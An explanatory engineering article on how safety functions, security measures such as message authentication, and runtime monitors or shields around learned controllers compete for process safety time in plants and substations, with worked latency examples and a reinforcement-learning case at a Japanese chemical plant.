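# Conflicts between safety and security in industrial control, and what they mean for runtime monitors and shields around learned controllers

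## Control, protection and learned controllers in a plant

An industrial control system measures a physical process, such as distilling a chemical or compressing a gas, and adjusts it to keep it within the range its operators want. Many of these processes can kill people when they go wrong, so plants also have automatic protection, which shuts equipment down or otherwise makes it safe when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit. The engineering discipline concerned with this protection is called functional safety. A second discipline, industrial security, has developed to keep intruders out as plants have connected their controllers to ordinary computer networks. The two can interfere with each other. For example, a security check that blocks forged commands takes time and may also block genuine ones.

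Learned controllers raise a related problem. Their behaviour comes from training, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Engineers can rarely work out in advance how such a controller will respond to every situation, so they put other components around it. A runtime monitor checks the running controller against a safety condition and raises an alarm or triggers a switch. A shield blocks, replaces or corrects the controller's unsafe commands before they reach the plant. Like authentication or a firewall, a monitor or shield is an added check in a control path, with its own delay, false alarms and failures. How far lessons about one kind of check apply to the other depends on where each sits and what it can delay.

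### From sensor to valve

In a vessel that holds gas under pressure, a sensor turns the pressure into an electrical signal. A controller reads the signal at fixed intervals, compares it with a setpoint (the target value) and calculates a new position for a valve. An actuator, usually a motor or an air-driven piston, then moves the valve, the pressure changes, and the loop repeats. Most such loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which bases each correction on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Many plants also run advanced process control (APC), which predicts the response of the process from a mathematical model and sends setpoints to the PID loops. All of this is part of the basic process control system (BPCS), which runs the process day to day.

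The safety instrumented system (SIS) sits beneath the basic process control system (BPCS). It has its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers, because a BPCS fault is one of the likelier reasons for needing protection, and the failure of a shared component could disable both systems at once. Most of the time, the SIS only compares a measurement with a fixed trip point. When the measurement crosses that point, the SIS drives the plant to a safe state, for instance by shutting a feed valve. Many designs use power to hold the valve open, so that a broken wire or a loss of power closes it.

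Engineers count the SIS as one of several layers of protection. For the pressure vessel, the layers might be the BPCS, an alarm that an operator responds to, the SIS, and a mechanical relief valve that the gas pressure forces open. To decide whether the layers are enough, engineers multiply the frequency of dangerous control failures by the probability that each remaining layer fails. Suppose that control of the vessel fails dangerously once in ten years, that the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and that the SIS and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of a burst is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or once in a million years.

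The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020), which extends the method to cyber attacks, notes that traditional risk assessment considers only physical failures. An intruder who controls a computer with access to both the BPCS and the SIS can disable two layers at once, and the calculated frequency is then far too low.

### Safety functions and how engineers grade them

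A safety function is an automatic action that brings a plant to a safe state when a dangerous condition is detected. A demand is an occasion when the plant needs that action. Demands are rare, so a safety function can stay broken for months before anybody notices. Engineers therefore grade it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not act when needed. For a single channel with no backup, a common approximation is λT/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go unnoticed and T is the time between full tests. With one such failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the probability is about 0.0044.

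For functions that face no more than one demand a year, the international standard IEC 61508 uses this probability to define four safety integrity levels (SIL):

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The function in the example falls within the SIL 2 range, but it would also have to meet the standard's design and management requirements. When demands are more frequent, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

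A safety function must act before a dangerous deviation leads to a hazardous event. The process safety time is the time between the two if nothing intervenes. A Siemens manual for safety controllers, *Compendium Part B* (2016), requires the maximum response time of a safety function to be shorter than the process safety time, and instructs engineers always to plan with that maximum, even if the function usually responds faster. Any check on the path of the safety function uses part of the process safety time.

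A safety function can also fail by shutting the plant down when there is no danger, which is called a spurious trip. This stops production, and the restart takes the plant through conditions that have their own hazards. Measures that make missed trips less likely tend to make spurious trips more likely, and vice versa. If a plant has two pressure sensors and either can trip it, the function still works when one sensor is dead, but a false reading from either sensor shuts the plant down. If both sensors must agree, spurious trips become rare, but one dead sensor disables the function. Many plants use three sensors and trip when any two agree. This requires more equipment, but a single faulty sensor can then neither prevent a trip nor cause one.

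### Security and its adversary

Safety and security in industrial control protect different things. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on AI in the computers and networks that control physical processes. In this guidance, safety always means functional safety, which concerns harm to people and property. Security means preserving properties of information and information systems, chiefly confidentiality, integrity and availability.

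Office networks usually rank confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. Kriaa (2016), in a doctoral thesis on the joint analysis of safety and security risks, reverses this order for industrial control. Availability comes first because a continuous process needs uninterrupted data and commands. Confidentiality comes last because disclosure of plant data should not in itself cause a safety problem. These priorities limit what security staff can do. Software updates often require a restart, but a running plant can seldom be interrupted at short notice, and a command that could wait in an office system may have to reach an actuator in real time.

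Safety and security differ more deeply in the causes of harm they assume. According to Johnson and Kelly's *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019), safety engineers assume random and unintentional failures and a benevolent operator. Security engineers assume intelligent attackers whose methods keep changing. This affects what each group can calculate. The λ in the formula above is meaningful because equipment of a given type fails at a fairly steady rate, so past failures are a guide to future ones. An attack depends on the attacker's skill and motives, so, as Kriaa notes, security specialists do not always accept the use of probabilities. The two disciplines' grades differ accordingly. Risktec's *Cyber-security meets functional safety*, an overview from a risk consultancy, contrasts the precise definitions of the SILs with the much more subjective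 security levels used in industrial security.

Good safety practice can look like bad security practice. Safety certification calls for a transparent argument that the system is safe, but Johnson and Kelly point out that an attacker could use the same argument to find the system's weaknesses.

Plant engineers can no longer safely assume that the SIS is out of an intruder's reach. Kriaa notes that outside vendors increasingly need remote access to the SISs of offshore oil and gas installations, over networks that include the Internet. The Triton malware, known since December 2017, targeted the safety system of a plant believed to be in Saudi Arabia. According to Risktec, the plant shut down and no harm followed.

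Most of this work builds on three standards. IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries, such as chemicals, oil and gas. IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial automation and control systems.

### How safety and security measures relate

Pietre-Cambacedes and Bouissou (2010), in *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)*, distinguished four relations between safety and security: conditional dependency, mutual reinforcement, antagonism (conflict) and independence. Much of the later literature has adopted these distinctions.

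Conditional dependency means that safety depends on security, or security on safety. A SIS that trips on high pressure needs a correct pressure reading. If an intruder can freeze that reading at a harmless value, the SIS will not trip, even if the pressure rises until the vessel bursts. Security can also depend on safety. Kriaa describes an accident in which safety alarms take priority on the operators' screens, so the operators do not see signs of an intrusion.

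Mutual reinforcement means that a measure taken for safety also helps security, or the reverse. *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems* (Kavallieratos, Katsikas and Gkioulos, 2020) gives the example of event logs, which can help a plant both detect attacks and anticipate accidents. Kriaa takes another example from work by Novak. Safety networks commonly attach a checksum to each message to catch transmission errors. A message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed with a shared secret key, can catch those errors too. It also exposes deliberate changes, which an attacker could hide from an ordinary checksum by recomputing the checksum.

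The standard example of conflict is an exit door in a restricted area of the plant. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) uses it as a test case for analysis methods. Locking the door keeps burglars out but traps people inside during a fire. The conflict is strict because the same lock state is a cause of harm in one analysis and the defence in the other.

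Independence means that a measure in one field does not affect the other. Suppose a plant installs a second, identical controller that takes over when the first breaks down. Safety improves but security does not, because any software flaw an attacker can exploit in one controller is also in the other. Kriaa considers such cases worth identifying because they correct the common belief that a safety assessment will also catch security risks.

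These relations depend on where a measure is used, and a single measure can have more than one of them. The MAC that reinforces safety by catching corrupted messages also takes time to compute and check, and this delay conflicts with safety when a safety function must act quickly. The choice of relation can affect the outcome of an assessment. In the case study in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022), the same events led to very different results depending on how they interacted.

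Kolb and colleagues compared fourteen modelling methods and concluded that the exact nature of the interaction between safety and security remains poorly understood. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a systematic review of 213 publications, found that researchers concentrate on conflict and impairment, seldom analyse synergies, and study the effect of security on safety far more often than the reverse. The literature is therefore more useful for identifying problems between the two disciplines than for estimating how often they occur or what a plant might save by planning safety and security together.

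### What learned controllers do in plants now

Learned controllers differ in how directly they control the valve. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, distinguishes programs that propose setpoints to an operator, programs that enter setpoints into an existing PID or APC system, and programs that set the valve position themselves. An operator can ignore a bad proposal. A bad setpoint still has to pass through a conventional loop, and engineers have usually limited that loop's range and speed. A bad valve position goes straight to the plant unless something checks it first.

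Plants appear to use learned models most often for advice and prediction. Most of the examples in CISA's guidance are models that detect early signs of equipment trouble, forecast maintenance or make recommendations to operators. However, some controllers close to the machinery run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing.

The longest public record of a learned controller that moves valves is probably from Yokkaichi, Japan. ENEOS Materials, which was part of JSR Corporation until April 2022, makes butadiene there, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators of one distillation column used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes because conventional control could not hold the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. A reinforcement-learning algorithm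 called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, now adjusts the valves.

The companies moved towards direct control in steps. They trained the controller on a simulator of the plant and checked its behaviour against past and live operating data. For six months, operators reviewed the valve positions it proposed and typed in those they accepted. It then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption in March 2023, after nearly a year of operation through temperature swings of about 40°C, and reported a 40 per cent cut in steam use. Control Global reports that by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years.

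These figures come from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The 40 per cent figure is relative to manual control and covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. Four years without a problem traceable to the model is good evidence of everyday stability but weak evidence about rare events. If dangerous errors occurred at random, a record of none in four years would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.75 a year.

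ENEOS constrained the AI with rule-based limits, kept the existing alarms and interlocks (rules that block an action unless set conditions hold) active, and let operators stop the AI and return to conventional control. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials. The rule-based limits are in effect a simple shield, and conventional control is the fallback controller, a simpler, trusted one that takes over from the learned controller.

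The operators also acted as a kind of monitor. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators telephoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run continued without a takeover, so these were false alarms, and a stricter rule for stopping the AI would have made them interrupt the run.

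A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated FKDPP agents were directly controlling acid gas removal there, which uses an amine solvent to strip acidic gases from the raw gas. In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and power use by about 5 per cent, with significantly fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way. As at Yokkaichi, the agents work through the plant's existing control system and rely on its safety functions.

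Announcements from 2026 suggest wider ambitions. In June, Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reported on a system for the petrochemicals company Borouge International. A Chinese company release in November, PR Newswire's *中控技术TPT获人民日报报道 赋能京博石化迈向AI驱动自主运行* (2026), presented a time-series model from the automation firm SUPCON as a step towards autonomous operation at Jingbo Petrochemical. The same month, Evonik described using AI to save energy in Evonik Oxeno's chemical plants. Such announcements are evidence of what suppliers and owners are aiming for, but they carry less weight than a year of measured operation on one column.

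### A slow case and a fast case

The Yokkaichi column leaves plenty of time for an added check, since people once adjusted it by hand every 15 minutes. Other equipment leaves much less time. Two hypothetical cases show the range. In both, a learned controller moves the valves in normal operation, with a separate SIS as the layer below it.

In the slow case, the pressure in a vessel can rise by at most 0.2 bar per second, the SIS trips at 10 bar, and the vessel's limit is 12 bar. The process safety time, measured from the trip point, is (12 − 10) / 0.2 = 10 seconds.

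The fast case is a compressor, which needs a minimum flow of gas called the surge limit. Below this limit, the gas can no longer advance against the pressure ahead of it, and the flow repeatedly reverses and recovers, which can wreck the machine. In this example, the flow can fall towards the surge limit by at most 1 percentage point of its rated value every 10 milliseconds. The trip line is 15 points above the limit, so the process safety time is 15 × 10 = 150 milliseconds.

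Both figures are for the fastest possible deviation, which a safety function must be designed to handle. A 50-millisecond delay on the safety function's path would use 0.5% of the time available for the vessel and a third of the time available for the compressor.

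## The time a safety function has, and what an added check takes from it

A safety function is complete only when the valve has closed or the breaker has opened, so its response time covers everything from the sensor to the actuator. Marszal (2000), in *Process Safety Time*, lists eight steps that take up this time: sensing the condition, filtering the input signal, reading it into the controller, running the program, waiting out any delay that engineers have set to ignore noise, writing the output, filtering it, and moving the actuator all the way. If a second controller takes part, *Compendium Part B* adds the time to send the message between the two controllers and the second one's processing time.

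In refineries and chemical plants, the sensor and the valve are often the slowest parts of a safety function. According to a table of typical response times in the refining magazine PTQ (*Revamps 2025 Issue*), a directly mounted pressure sensor takes 0.5 to 1 second, and a temperature sensor in a protective tube can take 40 seconds. The safety logic takes 0.1 to 1.5 seconds, and a shutdown valve takes 0.5 to 2 seconds per inch of its size.

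The total response time must stay below the process safety time, which is 10 seconds for the pressure vessel. A design might allow 1 second for the sensor, 1 second for the logic and 6 seconds for a 6-inch valve, for an acceptable total of 8 seconds. An 8-inch valve of the same type would raise the total to 10 seconds, and the design would no longer meet the limit.

Engineers must also check when the measured time starts. The IEC definition of process safety time counts from the original failure, but a safety function cannot act until the measurement reaches the trip point. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025), an article in the same magazine, therefore splits process safety time into the time to trip and the response time that remains. The figures for the vessel and the compressor start at the trip point, so all of that time is available for the response.

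A common rule, which Marszal also gives, is to use no more than half the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls this somewhat arbitrary. Response times grow between overhauls because valves stick and sensors foul, and the rule leaves room for growth of about 7 per cent a year, compounded over ten years. Dearden considers that rate disconcertingly high and suggests 2 per cent for sensors and valves in clean service. At 2 per cent simple growth, the vessel's 8-second response would take 9.6 seconds after ten years, which is still within the process safety time, although the design breaks the half rule from the start.

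### Why the average does not count

A safety function gets one attempt at each demand, so its average response time is a poor guide to whether it will act in time. *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (Beuster, Doebbert and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on a small production cell whose emergency stop and light barrier reached the controller over short-range radio and a private 5G network. The response took 66.8 milliseconds on average. More than 99 per cent of responses took less than 99 milliseconds, and the slowest took 113.5. If the hazard had required a response within 99 milliseconds, up to one response in a hundred would have come too late, even though the average was well within the limit. One in a hundred is the highest failure probability that SIL 2 permits, so late responses alone could use up the whole allowance.

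For the safety calculation, Beuster and colleagues added up the longest time they had measured in each segment of the path. This gave 149.6 milliseconds, although no single response had taken that long. The sum assumes that every segment is at its slowest at the same moment. Segments can slow down together because they can share a cause of delay. For example, a disturbance in the plant can set off a burst of alarms that loads the whole network.

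Even 149.6 milliseconds is an estimate, because it comes from measurements. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes IEC 61784-3, the standard for safety communication over industrial networks, which allows measurements only as a plausibility check on a worst-case calculation. To guarantee a limit, the system needs some way to enforce it when network delays exceed any that have been measured.

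### The black channel and its watchdog

Safety messages often share a network with ordinary traffic, and certifying every switch, router and radio on it for safety would be costly. Safety protocols therefore treat the network as a "black channel" that may lose, delay, repeat or corrupt any message, and the devices at the two ends do all the checking.

The OPC Foundation's *OPC UA Safety* (2026) explains how this works in OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging industrial data. The receiving device, or consumer, sends a request with a new sequence number. The sending device, or provider, copies the number into its response and adds the safety data, an identity code and a checksum. A wrong sequence number reveals a repeated or misplaced message, and a wrong identity code reveals one from the wrong device. The checksum misses fewer than one in 2.5 billion corrupted messages.

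A message can pass all these checks and still arrive too late. To catch this, the consumer runs a watchdog, a timer that it restarts just before each request. If no valid response arrives before the timer runs out, the consumer passes fail-safe substitute values to the safety program instead of live ones, and the program brings the plant to its safe state. The consumer times the whole exchange on its own clock, so the two devices do not need synchronised clocks.

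*Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) covers portable control panels that must keep signalling to a machine that they are still connected. Their watchdog times are typically below 30 milliseconds, and some are below 10.

The black channel also adds delay. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, measured an average delay of 15.4 milliseconds over private 5G without the safety layer and 27.0 milliseconds with it. The delay is longer mainly because, with the safety layer, each value needs a request as well as a response.

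These checks catch accidental errors but not deliberate forgeries. OPC Foundation's *Overview of OPC UA Safety* leaves security requirements to a separate risk analysis under IEC 62443. A firewall or encrypted tunnel between the two devices becomes part of the black channel. The safety protocol can work through it without being redesigned, but the added delay counts toward the watchdog's time limit.

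### The two formulas

OPC Foundation's *Safety communication layer management* limits the time that communication can add to a safety function:

communication share ≤ 2 × consumer timeout + consumer cycle time

The consumer timeout is the watchdog setting. The consumer cycle time is the longest interval between two runs of the consumer's program, which checks the timer once per run.

The factor of two covers unlucky timing followed by a fault. Suppose the provider answers a request just before it detects a dangerous condition. Its response shows no danger and arrives just before the consumer's timer runs out. The consumer restarts the timer and sends another request, but this time the network loses a message. The timer runs out just after the consumer has checked it, so the consumer detects the timeout only on its next cycle. By then, two timeouts and one cycle have passed. An apparently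 earlier edition of the specification, also from the OPC Foundation, counted only one timeout, so calculations based on it may underestimate the delay.

To avoid spurious trips, the timeout must be at least as long as the slowest normal exchange, which is the sum of the worst-case request and response delays and the processing time at each end. If a security measure adds one millisecond to the round trip, the timeout grows by one millisecond and the worst-case response time grows by two.

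PROFIsafe, the older protocol on which OPC UA Safety is based, has a formula for the path from the input module to the output module:

response time = total worst-case delay + longest watchdog margin

The total worst-case delay is the time a signal takes when every component is working but is as slow as it can be. A component's watchdog margin is its watchdog time minus its own worst-case delay. This is the extra delay a failure can cause before the watchdog reacts. The formula allows for one failure at a time, so it includes only the longest margin.

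ABB's *Safety function response time*, from the manual for one of its safety controllers, gives several examples. In one, the input module takes 14.5 milliseconds, the controller 6, the output module 8, and the two transfers between them 10 each. A watchdog margin of 10 brings the total to 58.5 milliseconds. With an analogue input and a PROFINET network, the total is 135.5 milliseconds, half of which is a fixed delay in the input module.

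ABB counts half of each transfer's watchdog time as delay and treats the other half as the possible margin. In the first example, if a security measure forced both transfers' watchdogs up from 20 to 40 milliseconds, the total would rise by 30 milliseconds, to 88.5 milliseconds.

ABB tells engineers to set these watchdogs about 30 per cent above the longest time they observe. This is consistent with the rule against relying on measurements, because the watchdog enforces its limit even if the measurements missed the slowest messages. If engineers set the limit too low, the usual result is a spurious trip.

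### The compressor and the vessel

The compressor has 150 milliseconds between its trip line and the surge limit. Suppose its safety function uses an OPC UA Safety link with a timeout of 40 milliseconds and a cycle time of 10 milliseconds. Communication can then take up to 2 × 40 + 10 = 90 milliseconds. The sensor, logic and actuator take another 50, so the total is 140 milliseconds, which is within the 150 available.

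The plant now adds a security measure that lengthens the slowest round trip by 20 milliseconds. There are two ways to set the timeout:

| Design | Timeout | Communication | Sensor, logic and actuator | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added check | 40 ms | 90 ms | 50 ms | 140 ms | Fits in 150 ms |
| Added check, longer timeout | 60 ms | 130 ms | 50 ms | 180 ms | Too slow by 30 ms |
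| Added check, same timeout | 40 ms | 90 ms | 50 ms | 140 ms | Fits, but with more spurious trips |

The timeout must stay below 45 milliseconds to keep the total below 150. The compressor can therefore tolerate less than 5 milliseconds of extra round-trip delay.

Even the original design has little time to spare. If the 50 milliseconds for the sensor, logic and actuator grew by 2 per cent of the original figure each year, it would reach 60 after ten years, bringing the total to the full 150. The design already fails the half rule, because communication alone takes more than 75 milliseconds. The example also assumes a sensor and an actuator much faster than the pressure sensors and shutdown valves in the PTQ table.

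The same security measure also adds 40 milliseconds to the worst case on the vessel, but that is only 0.4 per cent of the 10 seconds available. Making the valve one inch larger would add at least twelve times as much time.

These totals leave out the computing time of the learned controller and any shield around it. That time would count only if the plant relied on the shield as the safety function.

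### Keeping the timeout short

The compressor's engineers could instead leave the timeout at 40 milliseconds, and the safety function would still respond in time. But if the security measure always adds its full 20 milliseconds, any exchange that used to take more than 20 milliseconds will take more than 40, and the watchdog will shut the compressor down.

Late messages can be extremely rare and still cause frequent trips. A link that completes 25 exchanges a second makes about 790 million a year. If one in a hundred million is late, the compressor trips about eight times a year.

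Short tests will not reveal delays this rare. In their 2026 study, Beuster and colleagues recorded 10,000 exchanges for each network configuration, which at 25 a second is less than seven minutes of operation. Even so, the networks differed widely. With the safety layer but no cryptography, exchanges averaged 5.5 milliseconds on Wi-Fi 6 and 27.0 on private 5G, while the slowest took 85.9 milliseconds on Wi-Fi and 52.4 on 5G. A 60-millisecond watchdog would therefore have tripped on Wi-Fi but not on 5G, even though Wi-Fi had the lower average.

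Some protocols let engineers tolerate occasional errors. OPC UA Safety can ignore an isolated corrupted message if the previous error was more than six minutes earlier for SIL 2, or more than an hour earlier for SIL 3. A correct response must still arrive before the watchdog timer expires, so this does not help when the network is slow.

In openSAFETY, another safety protocol, engineers choose how many lost messages to tolerate. The formula in Schneider Electric's *Safety Response Time for SLCv2* multiplies the permitted transmission time in each direction by the number of tolerated losses plus one. If the permitted time is 10 milliseconds each way, tolerating one loss raises the network's share of the response time from 20 to 40 milliseconds.

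Frequent trips can also indicate a fault. For SIL 2 and SIL 3, the OPC Foundation specification calls for a check of the installation if the consumer switches more than once a day to fail-safe values that an operator must acknowledge. Possible causes include interference and heavy network traffic, and the specification warns that skipping the check may be unsafe.

Spurious trips can create more risk than the safety function removes. Suppose one restart in 100,000 leads to a serious accident. Eight spurious trips a year would then cause 0.00008 serious accidents a year, 80 times the burst frequency calculated earlier for a pressure vessel with all its layers of protection.

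A trip can also affect other equipment. In the refinery steam system Gould describes, a loss of steam could set off a cascade of safety shutdowns. The system sprays water into hot steam to cool it, and a trip protects older downstream pipes that must not exceed 280°C. If the high-pressure spray fails, the steam reaches the lower trip point in 44 seconds, but the pipe wall takes 6 minutes 56 seconds to reach its limit. According to Gould, the designers therefore chose to wait five minutes before tripping. This gives the ordinary control system a chance to recover and still leaves 72 seconds for the safety function. If all the spray water fails, the steam reaches a higher trip point at 400°C, which triggers a shutdown without the delay. A delay of several minutes would not be possible for the compressor.

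Stopping is dangerous for some machines. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-legged robot that falls over if a stop cuts its power. When its safety link times out, the robot must instead stand still, which works only if its balance controller keeps running. The robot therefore relies on that controller to respond safely to any trip, even a spurious one.

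### Which processes have a real conflict

Published process safety times range from milliseconds to months. Marszal gives a few milliseconds for compressor surge, counted from the low-flow alarm, which is far less than the 150 milliseconds in the example. For overheated furnace tubes, the range is from minutes in the worst case to weeks or months in the best. Soponpalarom (2026), in *Process Safety Time (PST)*, a presentation from Chevron Thailand, gives values of several seconds for two types of gas-processing vessel. The table compares these times with the 40 milliseconds that the security measure added to the worst case:

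| Process | Process safety time | Share taken by 40 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor surge, Marszal | A few milliseconds | More than all of it |
| Compressor in the example | 150 ms | 27% |
| Suction scrubber, Soponpalarom | 4.6 to 6.0 s | 0.7 to 0.9% |
| Inlet separator, Soponpalarom | 5.5 to 15.3 s | 0.3 to 0.7% |
| Refinery steam pipe, Gould | 5 min 6 s to 6 min 56 s | About 0.01% |
| Furnace tubes, Marszal | Minutes to months | Negligible |

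For each of Soponpalarom's vessels, the lower figure is the amount of gas the vessel can still take before it reaches its limit, divided by the fastest net inflow. The higher figure comes from a dynamic simulation. For the inlet separator, the two methods differ by almost ten seconds, so a few tens of milliseconds added for security are well within the uncertainty.

A conflict over latency is therefore likely only where the process safety time is well below a second, mainly in fast rotating machinery, electrical equipment and machines that people work close to. *Interlock System Response Time*, an online note for instrument engineers, similarly recommends ordinary programmable controllers when the system has more than 200 milliseconds to react through one controller, or more than a second through several, and faster, more expensive hardware below those limits.

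Machine builders can sometimes gain time by placing a light barrier further from the moving parts, which takes more floor space. Beuster and colleagues (2024) assumed that a hand moves at up to 2 metres a second, so their response time of about 150 milliseconds required 0.3 metres between the barrier and the parts. Another 40 milliseconds would require 8 centimetres more. Engineers cannot gain time on a compressor by moving its surge limit further away.

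Safety functions can also act too late in slow processes. Soponpalarom reports several cases in which the safeguard was already too slow for the process, because designers had left out delays or because operating conditions had changed since the original design. Any added check makes the safeguard slightly slower still. But if a slow valve takes up several seconds, removing a security measure would save only milliseconds, and the plant would still need a faster valve or an earlier trip point.

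## Authenticating messages that must arrive in milliseconds

The compressor in the example can tolerate less than 5 milliseconds of extra round-trip delay, so whether authentication fits depends on the method. On a small processor, a message authentication code (MAC) takes tens of microseconds, while a digital signature takes several milliseconds. The best measurements of this difference come from electrical substations, where the most urgent messages must arrive within about 3 milliseconds and the first security standard called for signatures.

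### Checksums, MACs and signatures

A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from a message by a public rule. Suppose the rule is to add up the bytes, and the message is 10, 20, 30 with the checksum 60. If interference turns the 20 into 21, the receiver gets a sum of 61 and discards the message. But an attacker who changes the 20 to 90 can also change the checksum to 130, and the receiver will accept the forgery. Real safety checksums use rules that detect more errors, but anyone who knows the rule can still calculate a valid checksum.

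A MAC brings a secret key into the calculation. The common type known as HMAC relies on a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short value. Finding a second message with the same value is practically impossible. The sender calculates the tag in three steps:

1. Pad the key to 64 bytes and combine it with a fixed pattern.
2. Put the result in front of the message and hash the two together.
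3. Combine the padded key with a second fixed pattern, put this in front of the first hash, and hash again.

With the SHA-256 hash function, the tag is 32 bytes long. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and discards the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key cannot calculate the right tag for an altered message.

A digital signature uses a private key to sign and a public key to check. In the RSA scheme, the sender hashes the message to a number h and calculates the signature s = h^d mod n, the remainder after dividing h^d by n. Only the sender knows d, so no one else can produce the signature. Anyone can check it by calculating s^e mod n, where e and n are public, and comparing the result with their own hash of the message. With the toy values n = 33, d = 7 and e = 3, a hash of 4 gives the signature 16, and the receiver gets back 4 as the remainder after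 dividing 16³ = 4,096 by 33.

In the schemes that engineers tested for substations, n was usually 1,024 bits long. Signing at that length takes more than a thousand multiplications of very large numbers. Checking a signature is faster because e is usually small. With ordinary arithmetic, doubling the key length makes signing about eight times slower.

Neither a MAC nor a signature stops an attacker from recording a genuine message and sending it again later, so messages also need a counter or a timestamp, which the MAC or signature must cover.

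### Three milliseconds to open a breaker

When a protective relay in a substation detects a fault on a power line, circuit breakers have to cut the line off before the current damages equipment. In a digital substation, the relay sends the command to open the breakers over Ethernet as a GOOSE message (Generic Object Oriented Substation Event), a format from the communication standard IEC 61850. To save time, the relay sends it directly to a group of devices on the local network, without the usual Internet protocols. The devices don't acknowledge the message, so the relay repeats it, first in quick succession and then more slowly.

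*Protecting Time aware Real Time Traffic in the Smart Grid*, a presentation on substation networks, lists delivery time limits of 500 milliseconds for an operator's command, 20 for a fast automatic interaction, and 3 for a trip. The 3 milliseconds include time spent in software at both ends as well as on the network, so any cryptography has to fit within that limit too.

IEC 62351-6, the part of the power industry's security standard that covers these messages, recommended RSA signatures in its 2007 edition. In *The Protection of Substation Communications* (2010), Fuloria, Anderson and colleagues pointed out that the text first called for a MAC and then for a signature on the result. They suspected that the drafters had switched from MACs to signatures without editing the whole document. The specification also exempted urgent messages from encryption to spare slow processors, although signing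 takes far more computation than encrypting a short message.

Elbez, Keller and Hagenmeyer, in *Authentication of GOOSE Messages under Timing Constraints in IEC 61850 Substations*, compared their own timings with those from three earlier studies:

| Processor | RSA signature, 1,024-bit key | HMAC |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon X3440 server, 2.53 GHz | 0.3 ms | 0.004 ms |
| Programmable logic chip, 200 MHz | 1.9 ms | not tested |
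| Core 2 Duo PC, 2.2 GHz | 4 ms | not tested |
| BeagleBone Black board, 1 GHz | 5 to 7 ms | 0.023 ms |
| Pentium M PC, 1.7 GHz | 6.8 ms | not tested |
| Core i7-8550U laptop, 1.8 GHz | 9.2 ms | 0.016 ms |
| Core i5-3210M laptop, 2.5 GHz | 10 ms | not tested |
| Raspberry Pi 2 board, 1 GHz | 10 to 12 ms | 0.053 ms |

The HMAC keys were 16 or 32 bytes long, which makes little difference to speed because HMAC pads both to 64 bytes. RSASSA-PSS, the exact signature scheme the standard specifies, took 4.3 milliseconds on the i7 and 5.45 on the i5, which is still too long. Farooq, Hussain and Ustun (2019), in *Performance evaluation and analysis of IEC 62351-6 probabilistic signature scheme*, likewise found that none of the RSA variants they tested was fast enough for protection.

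Some of these RSA figures are probably too high. The i7 is a much newer chip than the Xeon but took thirty times as long, so differences in software or measurement method must explain much of the gap. The figures for the Pentium M, the Core 2 Duo and the logic chip are too low because they cover signing but not checking. On the two small boards, which are closest to the processors in substation equipment, RSA exceeded the limit while HMAC used less than 2 per cent of it. RSA would be slower still with the 2,048-bit keys that the US standards institute NIST was recommending by 2013.

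Special hardware could have made signatures fast enough, but Fuloria and colleagues found only one accelerator chip whose maker claimed it could sign and check messages with 1,024-bit keys within the limit, which they put at 4 milliseconds. A manufacturer using the chip would have had to redesign its equipment around it and depend on a single supplier for a part under strict export controls.

Lu, Wang and Ma (2012), in *Authentication and Integrity in the Smart Grid*, measured the share of messages that arrived on time rather than the average delay. They built a small substation network from computers with deliberately slowed processors. With 1,024-bit RSA signatures, fewer than 40 per cent of messages arrived within 3 milliseconds at 400 MHz, and just over 85 per cent did at 1.2 GHz. With a MAC, the share was almost the same as with no security, except at 600 MHz, where it was about 5 points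 lower, at close to 90 per cent. About half of the late messages at 600 MHz would therefore have been late without the MAC too. With a 10-millisecond limit, RSA on the faster processors performed about as well as no security.

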